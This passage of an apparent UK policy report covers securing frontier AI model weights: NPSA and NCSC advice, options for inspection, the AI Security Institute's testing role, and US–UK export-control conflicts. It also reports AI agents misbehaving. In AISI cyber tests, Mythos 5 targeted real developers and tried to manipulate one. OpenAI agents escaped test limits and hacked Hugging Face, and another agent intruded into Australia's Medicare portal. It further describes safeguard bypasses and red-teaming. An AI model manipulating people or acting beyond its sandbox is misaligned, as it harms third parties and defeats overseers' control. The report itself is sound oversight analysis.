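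The lab can assess how well it manages all this with NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model*, which has six levels and seven headings, the same ones that ISAC assesses for IPSA. Any business can take a free online version, which then recommends steps towards the next level, according to City Security Magazine's *Strengthen your organisation’s personnel security with the NPSA maturity assessment tool*. The heads of security and human resources should complete it separately, because differences between their answers will probably reveal the weak points. However, the lab is assessing itself, so a high score would prove little to an outsider.

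NPSA assesses doors, locks and safes submitted by manufacturers and lists approved products in its Catalogue of Security Equipment. Its Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems scheme tests whether equipment such as electronic door controls can resist hacking. A lab refitting its office could make catalogue listing and cyber assurance conditions of purchase. It should choose a door based on how long guards take to arrive. If the door resists attack for five minutes and the guards need fifteen, a burglar has ten minutes in the room.

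The booklet's rule on access applies to office visitors, although it has no separate section on them. Before a delegation arrives, the host could agree the route with security and tell staff which projects they may discuss.

On travel, NPSA and NCSC point out that some countries' security laws let the government read data stored in or sent through the country. A researcher going to a conference in such a country could take a loan laptop that cannot connect to the lab's systems. The lab could also suspend the researcher's right to copy weights until they return.

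NPSA's Think Before You Link campaign concerns foreign spies who pose as recruiters or consultants on professional networking sites. AI researchers hear from genuine recruiters so often that a rule to report every message would swamp the security team. The lab could ask for reports only of particular signs, such as payment for a private briefing, a free trip abroad or a request to move to an encrypted app. Reports from staff can stop an attack, as in 2020, when criminals reportedly offered a Tesla employee money to install malicious software at a factory and the plan failed because the employee told the company.

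### Where the NCSC takes over

NPSA advises on buildings and people, and the NCSC advises on computers and networks. The UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping deals with hidden microphones and similar devices. An attack can cross these boundaries. For example, if a spy bribes a technician to plug a device into a server, the lab needs NPSA's advice on the technician and the NCSC's on the server.

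Most of the published guidance on protecting AI models comes from cyber security bodies. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart led work on international guidelines for building AI systems securely. The guidelines warn of both weight theft and distillation, and recommend calculating a digital fingerprint of the weight files as soon as training ends. This would let a lab detect changes to the weights but not copying, which leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

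Later guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies for organisations that deploy AI recommends protecting weights and using strict access controls, audits, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and secure deletion, SecurityWeek reported. Deletion is easy to neglect in a lab that produces a new version of its model every few weeks.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* applies to any organisation that creates or adapts a model. The government describes the code as voluntary and wants it to lead to a global standard. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* allows developers to meet the code by methods other than those in its examples. This flexibility suits a field that changes quickly, but it would make it hard to prove that a lab had broken the code.

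More specific advice may come from the joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure. The UK government said the programme might study how to detect theft across the fast connections between AI chips, and how to verify that a computer is running exactly the approved weights. It planned to use industry's replies to shape technical pilots. AISI has also set out which technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need.

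NPSA is not a named partner in the research programme and seems to have published nothing specifically on model weights. A lab that wanted to build an isolated room for its weights would find general physical security advice on doors and guards, but no British guidance on who may carry a disk out of the room or how to search them.

### MI5's new centre for AI threats

The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced in October 2026, will not fill that gap, because its job is to inform the government. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers a single agreed assessment where departments might otherwise offer competing ones. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats.

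The role McCallum described for the centre included neither advising labs nor inspecting them. The centre could still help indirectly in two ways, though both are inferences. If it concluded that a foreign service was trying to recruit staff who handle weights, NPSA could warn the labs and suggest what to look for. The centre's assessments could also help officials decide which models would do SECRET-level harm if stolen, which no department now has a settled way of doing.

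### What oversight would need

For oversight, the government would need a standard, a right to enter and check, a duty on labs to report incidents, and a penalty.

The standard has to be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether a lab has failed it. NPSA recommends "proportionate" measures, which is sensible advice but leaves the lab to decide what is proportionate. An inspector could test, for example, a limit of 10 megabits per second on data leaving the room that holds the weights. Inspectors should also have the right to examine records and interview staff, because searching rooms reveals little about who copied a file.

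A duty to report is only useful if the lab notices the incident. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that ministers want their changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover near misses as well as serious AI incidents. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that would gain from more monitoring, told Muncaster that reporting rules would achieve little unless developers also monitored their AI agents. Baker cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. A covert theft of model weights could take even longer to discover.

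Britain already enforces security on private companies in two industries that resemble frontier AI in different ways. In civil nuclear power, the operator writes a security plan, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must approve it, and inspectors check that the operator follows it. In telecoms, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 places security duties on network companies and has Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforce them. Ministers write the detailed regulations and a code of practice, with technical advice from the NCSC. A company may depart from the code, but Ofcom can demand an explanation.

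| | NPSA's advice to a lab | Civil nuclear sites | Telecoms networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The lab chooses which guidance to follow | The operator proposes a plan; ONR approves it | Ministers, advised by the NCSC |
| Who inspects | Nobody | ONR | Ofcom, or an assessor it appoints |
| Right of entry | None | At any reasonable time | After a formal notice naming the premises |
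| Duty to report | None for stolen weights | Within 24 hours | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Penalty | None | Prosecution, with fines or prison | Up to 10% of relevant turnover |
| Who pays | The government for the advice, the lab for its own security | The operator, including charges that cover most of ONR's costs | The company, including Ofcom's reasonable costs for an assessment |

The nuclear rules are stronger at the start, because an operator needs an approved plan before it can hold the material. Under similar rules, a lab could not move a dangerous AI model into a building until an inspector had accepted the security arrangements. But reactors change slowly, while a lab may reorganise its computers every month, and each significant change could mean another wait for approval.

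The telecoms model fits a lab's ordinary work better than the nuclear model. Telecoms companies are commercial businesses with equipment at many sites, and their duties still apply when the equipment changes. They must also report some intrusions that have done no harm yet but could allow serious damage later. A lab should likewise have to report an intruder in an administrator's account, even if the intruder has taken no model weights. The best combination is probably telecoms-style duties for the whole lab and nuclear-style approval for the few places that hold its most dangerous models.

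Penalties vary greatly in size. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for cyber security failings that lasted four years. A telecoms company with a relevant turnover of £5 billion could face a penalty of up to £500 million, which, unlike Sellafield's fine, would be large enough to worry a frontier lab.

### Keeping the adviser separate from the inspector

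The government could give NPSA inspection powers instead of creating or choosing another body. NPSA already has MI5's knowledge of how spies work, which a separate inspector would have to borrow. Advice alone depends on the lab's goodwill. The company at Sellafield failed to follow its approved plan even though it knew that ONR could prosecute it. A lab with no inspector has less reason to keep its promises, and officials may not find out if it breaks them. Geller (2026) reported in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* that experts in a survey of national security practitioners thought government lacked this ability.

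The main argument against letting NPSA fine labs is that companies confide less in a body that can punish them. Suppose a lab notices that an engineer has downloaded far more data than usual, possibly for an innocent reason. If NPSA only advises, the head of security can call a contact immediately and ask whether the pattern looks familiar. If NPSA can also fine the lab for weak controls, the company's lawyers will want to establish the facts first, which gives the engineer several more days if they are a spy.

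This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to know because NPSA's dealings with companies are secret. Labs can also be slow to disclose problems even when they have no British inspector to fear, since they may be embarrassed, afraid of worrying investors, or unaware of the problem.

There are also practical objections to making NPSA the inspector. A lab must be able to challenge a penalty, so the inspector has to explain its evidence, perhaps in open court. MI5 often could not do so without revealing a source. NPSA would also have to judge security arrangements that its own advisers had recommended. And an American parent company might accept a British regulator in its London office more readily than foreign intelligence officers with a legal right to enter.

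RAND outlines four ways to secure frontier AI. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, authorise developers to supply its own departments, leave certification to an industry consortium, or rely on self-regulation with more help from officials. The last option is fairly close to NPSA's present role. An industry consortium would know the technology best, but its members, only three of which are in London, would be certifying each other.

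NPSA should therefore remain an adviser, and a separate body should enforce the standard. This could be AISI, an existing regulator or a new body created by law. NPSA and the NCSC would help write the standard and train the inspectors but take no part in decisions about penalties. The cost would be small. Ten inspectors at £150,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost £1.5 million, or £500,000 for each of the three labs if they paid equally. The greater risk is that, with so few companies to inspect, inspectors become too friendly with them or leave to work for them, so inspectors should rotate and wait a fixed period before joining a lab.

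NPSA and the inspector would need a rule on what they tell each other. The NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can fine companies for losing personal data, agreed such a rule in 2023. The NCSC does not pass on what a company tells it about a cyber incident without the company's consent, and the ICO may reduce a fine if the company sought the NCSC's help. NPSA could promise labs the same confidentiality. A lab would still have to report a serious theft to the inspector within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, so that it could not hide the theft by telling only NPSA in confidence.

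## What the AI Security Institute can and cannot check

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already works with all three labs, which makes it an obvious candidate to inspect them. But its work for them concerns how models behave, so a lab could cooperate fully with every AISI test while keeping its weights on a badly protected server.

### What AISI does for a lab

AISI is best known for testing models before release. In a cyber test, its staff give the model a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and a goal such as taking control of it, then record how far the model gets. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

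AISI also tests safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Its staff try to get round them and tell the lab what worked, so it can fix the weaknesses before customers find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, a figure from the government's own annual report.

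Google DeepMind has given AISI models to test since November 2023 and has since added joint research. The company announcement *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three main research subjects: monitoring a model's written reasoning, the effects of models on people's wellbeing, and the effects of AI on the labour market. The company also promised to share "proprietary models, data and ideas". Theft of model weights is not one of the three subjects, although the announcement mentions security research in general. The memoranda with the labs provide for further exchanges of technical information.

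All of this depends on the labs' consent. AISI cannot order a lab to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give it that power.

### Testing a model and inspecting its storage

A capability test and a security inspection answer different questions and need different people.

| | Capability test | Security inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could someone do with this model? | Could someone steal this model? |
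| Access needed | A connection to the model, preferably with its safeguards off | Buildings, networks, access logs and staff |
| Typical method | Set the model a task on a cyber range | Try to send a dummy file out of the data centre |
| Skills | Machine learning, hacking, biology | Network defence, physical security, insider threats |
| When the result goes out of date | When the lab changes the model | When the lab changes its computers, staff or premises |
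| AISI's role now | Central | Outside its usual work |

AISI's testing overlaps with protective security in a few places. For example, AISI could measure how easily a rival might imitate a model from its answers. It could also test whether an outsider can trick an AI agent working on a lab's own systems into sending files out. Neither test would show how many copies of the weights exist or who can access them.

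*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving has worked closely with the labs, and his remark fits RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet achievable. But he did not distinguish between the labs or cite an inspection. Ministers cannot get a firmer answer about the labs' security from AISI's test results.

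### How a test result could trigger stronger protection

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest cyber test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built the simulated network in consultation with the NCSC, gave it stronger defences than the range that Mythos Preview beat in April, and did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and took five hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median cost was $168.

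The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

However, switching off the safeguards was the right choice for judging the harm from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so the thief would have something close to the model AISI tested.

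Under the harm test for classification, a model that could help a hostile state disable infrastructure belongs at SECRET, with protection at about SL4. The Zero Energy result is a good reason for an official to ask OpenAI how it guards the weights, although it does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could shut down a real power company, whose security team might notice the attack and respond. The NCSC responded by telling organisations that might be attacked to reassess their resilience, but the government has no matching procedure for telling the developer to guard the model better.

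Such a procedure could be simple:

1. AISI sends its result to the department that lists dangerous models.
2. Officials compare it with a threshold they set in advance, such as breaking into a hardened network in more than half of all runs.
3. The department tells the lab what level of protection the weights need, and by when.
4. An inspector visits the places that hold the weights and checks the protection.

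AISI's test helps only with the first two steps. GPT-6.2 Astra would have performed equally well on Zero Energy whether OpenAI kept its weights in an isolated enclosure or on an ordinary cloud server.

A model's weights may also exist for weeks or months before AISI tests them, and this is when they are worth most to a thief. The lab should therefore begin with the protection it expects the finished model to need, based on its own tests during training, and relax it if AISI finds the model less dangerous than expected. If the lab waited for AISI's result, it would have to build more secure storage while the weights stayed in the old storage.

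### What AISI itself must protect

Early access to models makes AISI a target. AISI can run a cyber test remotely while the model stays on the lab's computers, so it may not need a copy of the weights. But a spy who stole a tester's login could use an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the Zero Energy result suggests that each attack might cost less than $200.

AISI also learns which methods defeat a lab's safeguards and, through joint research, some of the lab's unpublished ideas. Like a lab's own key methods, this information can be so short that a download limit wouldn't stop someone from taking it, so AISI has to control who reads its reports and where they keep them.

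Some of the rules for how the AI Security Institute (AISI) stores technical secrets are public. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so it must follow the government's classification policy and security standard. Google's memorandum adds no terms for storing technical secrets.

AISI has also disclosed problems with keeping models inside its tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 test attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without safety filters, targeted real software developers and tried to manipulate one of them.

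These were failures of containment, and they do not show that a spy could have stolen anything from AISI. AISI also deserves credit for finding and reporting them. Still, a connection that lets a model reach the outside world might also let data out, so before sending a more capable model, a lab could reasonably ask what AISI has changed. If AISI is to advise other organisations on security, the NCSC or another outside body should check AISI's own security arrangements and share the findings with the labs in confidence.

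### The interruption in September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model mentions outside testing by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI.

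Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale that day with stricter safeguards. AISI could presumably study Fable 5.1 as a customer. But it lost the chance to test the model before release and lost access to the less restricted version, which is more useful for measuring danger.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic publicly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In private, officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

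On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched that week. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

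An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said it was also "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems, and each extra organisation with access to the model is another place a spy could steal it from. But AISI's tests can reveal dangers that American testers miss. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI had more overall capacity than its US counterpart.

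The claim that this was the policy for every new model is harder to accept, because only weeks earlier AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House may have adopted the policy later than the official implied, or applied it unevenly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not check what it said about allies.

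It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher attributes the withholding to the request, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before Politico's report. When it announced the model, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that Washington had some say. CNBC's sources had claimed in July that the administration was deciding who could use the labs' restricted models, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

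AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give AISI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately confirmed this to Reuters, but the report is consistent with Narayan's statement to MPs about working with the labs and Washington to retain access.

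### What happens when a third party withdraws access

AISI's memoranda with the labs do not bind either side, and they could never have bound the White House. AISI's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US administration as well as that of the companies. If the administration objected, AISI and the labs could be unable to cooperate even if both wanted to.

Observers disagreed about how much this matters. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Others countered that Anthropic withheld one model while OpenAI continued to share its own, and the later restoration of access supports their view. Still, AISI could miss several models in a 17-day gap, since the two companies launched three on a single day that September.

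A security scheme should not depend on AISI having tested the model. If AISI has not tested a new model, the lab should protect it at least as well as its most dangerous earlier model. Otherwise a lab could avoid the cost of stronger protection by withholding the model, and a White House instruction to withhold it could unintentionally have the same effect. A British law requiring labs to share models would reduce reliance on their goodwill, but a company could then face conflicting instructions from two governments.

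### Tester, adviser or host

AISI could continue to test capabilities and leave the inspection of weights to others. This would keep its technical staff on the work they do best and encourage labs to speak freely, as NPSA's advisory role does. It would also give the US government less reason to see AISI as a British attempt to govern American companies.

However, a dangerous finding might lead to nothing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. MPs have similar doubts. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Narayan later accepted that testing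 was not enough and said countries must build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). Compulsory testing would solve the access problem more directly than changing AISI's role, but it would not show whether the weights were safe.

As technical adviser to a security regulator, AISI could recommend which models need SL4 protection and explain how a thief might use them. It could also build a cyber range that copies the design of a lab's weight storage and have the newest model try to break in. If the model succeeded, the regulator would learn that the design was weak before a spy did. Even if the model failed, an inspector would still have to check that the lab's real system matched the design.

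Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar scheme for firms that evaluate AI models, in which AISI would help set the requirements for sensitive work and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that met them. They warn that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. Advising on the security of model weights would add to the staff's workload, and AISI would still need NPSA and the NCSC for buildings, insiders and networks.

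Like NPSA, AISI would need a rule on what it and the regulator tell each other. AISI would pass on capability results, which the regulator needs to set the level of protection, but would keep research discussions confidential unless it learned of a serious theft.

The third role is to host experts who work inside the labs. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, suggested on 30 November that independent experts could be embedded there, but did not say who would employ them. His office also said he was offering AISI's expertise to companies that wanted independent evaluation, so any such arrangement would be voluntary for now.

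The day before Burnham spoke, AISI's two directors made one of the better arguments for putting an expert inside a lab, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, they said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, but believed that capabilities might advance faster than the ability to control them. The passages concern loss of control and do not mention theft. But if the directors are right, a lab may use its most valuable models internally for months before it has a product to release. An expert in the building would be there during those months, while testers who wait for the release would arrive too late.

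An expert based in the lab could also see how people behave between inspections. For example, a written policy might allow 12 engineers to copy the weights, but if the expert sat near them, they could learn that the engineers often shared an account.

American evaluators already have arrangements of this kind. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

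These groups mainly study AI models, so their agreements are a better precedent for giving outsiders access than for inspecting security. The agreements also leave room for disputes over what the public may read. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not address the redactions, according to Byrne's published transcript. A security inspector would have good reason to keep some findings from the public, but the lab should have no power to redact what goes to the regulator.

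Embedding experts in the labs also creates a security risk, because each expert is one more person whom a foreign service could bribe or impersonate. To reduce this risk, the Cabinet Office could sponsor AISI's staff for vetting, which it cannot do for a lab's engineers, and the experts could keep their notes on the lab's systems. If AISI matched METR's six people at each of the three labs, it would need 18 experts, a large commitment for an institute with just over 100 technical specialists. The labs could also hire them away, since AISI pays less than the private sector.

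The US administration's attitude is a bigger obstacle. METR is an American non-profit, while AISI's staff work for a foreign government. The administration asked companies to keep finished models from AISI, so it might well object to British officials watching unfinished ones in California.

The adviser role is the best choice for now, because AISI can take it on without new access to the labs and it uses testing that AISI already does. Embedding is worth a small trial at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, with two vetted experts and written permission to read the access logs for weights held abroad. The trial should cover the training of at least one new model, and the experts should tell the regulator, or the Cabinet Office until there is one, whenever they are refused access.

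## Conflicts between US and UK demands on London staff and data

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing the company's two newest models unless Anthropic obtained a licence. A British engineer in London would have lost access even with the highest UK clearance, and no British official could have restored it. The restriction lasted 18 days. Any protective security scheme for London labs will have to allow for similar orders, because both governments can make demands about the same staff and data.

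### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 had the stricter set and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defending networks. Three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

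Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. The shutdown also cut off AISI, which was evaluating the new models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the one working attack. Lutnick's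 letter mentioned a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but gave no evidence that an outsider could check.

### Whether the letter was lawful

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a specific export now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

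Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a company's exports might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern. The second ground fits poorly with a ban that also covered Britons and Canadians.

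It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. The argument that something is exported is strongest for the weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes as the technology itself. A customer who types a question receives only an answer. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the underlying code or technology is not transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a customer can copy much of a model by distillation. But the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

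A narrower letter that covered only the weights would therefore be much harder to challenge in court. It would mainly affect a lab's own foreign staff and would not affect ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian software developers working in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the suit once access returned.

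### How the restriction ended

Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter.

| Date | Event | What US export law let a British Anthropic employee use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Both |
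| 12 June | First letter | Neither, without a licence |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Third letter ends the licence requirement | Both |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 | Both |

For four days, then, a British employee could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one. Even this exemption may not have applied to everyone in London, because it covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees", and someone employed by a British subsidiary might not have counted.

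To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with government testers, and prompt warning of serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

The department still has the power it used. In the second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

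The standing rules on model weights have meanwhile loosened. A January 2025 rule put some weights on the US control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. The same rule tightened controls on chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the department has narrowed its old position on remote access without abandoning it. A London engineer probably needs no US licence to work on an ordinary commercial model today, but another letter could change that within hours.

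### What a British clearance was worth

Suppose a British engineer with Developed Vetting (DV) was using Mythos 5 in London to study flaws in the Ministry of Defence's logistics system. DV gives no right to use anything that belongs to Anthropic, and the June letter made no exception for people vetted by an allied government.

Reassigning the work within the London office would not have helped much. US rules do not treat American citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, so an American in San Francisco needed no licence. But the letter also covered exports to any destination, so sending the model to an American in London would have needed one. The London subsidiary was itself a foreign person, because the definition includes companies not incorporated in the United States.

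A British security clearance does have some value under the ordinary US export rules. When a British company authorised to receive controlled US technology shares it with an employee from a third country, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally treats this as a further export to the employee's country, called a deemed re-export. BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* lists exceptions, and one way to qualify is to hold a security clearance from the host government. A Brazilian engineer in London with Security Check (SC) clearance could therefore qualify if the engineer was a permanent employee and the lab had effective procedures to prevent diversion.

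This exception could not have helped in June because it applies only if the British company is already allowed to receive the technology, and the letter had removed that permission.

### True conflicts and stricter rules

US and UK laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. More often, one country forbids something that the other allows, and a lab can satisfy both by following the stricter rule. The June letter was mostly of this second kind. No British law entitled the engineer to use Mythos 5, so Anthropic could comply without committing an offence in London. Complying might have breached a contract, but a well-drafted contract would excuse a delay caused by a government order.

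Britain could turn such a case into a true conflict by using the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid businesses in the UK to comply with certain foreign trade controls that damage British trading interests. Ministers used it in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. They directed four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to honour their contracts. John Brown shipped its turbines, and the US cut the company off from American oil and gas technology until Reagan lifted the controls that November.

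A similar direction to an AI lab would probably fail. John Brown's turbines were in a British factory, but the lab's parent company can disable a model from California, where British ministers cannot stop it. The direction would also force the London staff to choose which government to disobey. It might have some effect if a complete copy of the model were already running in Britain, but the lab would then expect no more updates.

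### Export rules in both directions

Under BIS's *Part 734*, US export rules cover all items of US origin, wherever they are. If a lab trains a model in Texas and keeps a copy in London, moving that copy to a British ministry could count as an in-country transfer. The June letter required a licence for such transfers too.

If London researchers improve an American model, the result may still come under US export rules. For most destinations, software made abroad is exempt if controlled American software accounts for no more than 25% of its value. If a London team adds £50 million of value to a model whose American component is worth £450 million, the American share is 90%, far above the limit. Only controlled content counts, so the calculation matters less now that model weights are no longer on the US control list, but it would matter again if the Commerce Department restored them.

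US rules cover every item in the United States, whatever its origin. If a researcher in London emails a new training method to California, the copy there becomes subject to those rules, and a future order could stop colleagues from sending an improved version back. The lab should therefore keep a complete master copy of London's own research in London.

Under British export controls, sending controlled technology abroad by email or other electronic means is an export, even when it goes to a parent company. Most AI research does not appear on the British control lists, and an open licence lets registered exporters send most listed dual-use technology to the United States. A few specialised models might need an individual licence. If only one country's law requires a licence, the lab can comply with both countries' laws by waiting for it.

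US restrictions based on nationality can conflict directly with UK law. A future letter might exempt British employees in London but bar a Chinese colleague who does the same job. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, and an employer cannot normally justify direct race discrimination. The Act has an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but it is doubtful that a measure protecting American security would qualify. Giving the colleague access would risk a US prosecution of the parent company, and refusing access would risk an employment claim against the subsidiary.

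In June, Anthropic avoided this choice by switching off the models for everyone. A lab could do the same within one team by limiting everyone to an older model. If the restriction lasted months, it would be better to ask BIS to allow access based on clearance and individual risk instead of citizenship. The exception for deemed re-exports already does this in part.

BIS also assigns a release to the country of the recipient's latest citizenship or permanent residence. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British even if they keep their Indian passport. A lab that records only country of birth could exclude people whom neither government requires it to exclude.

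### Orders for data held in London

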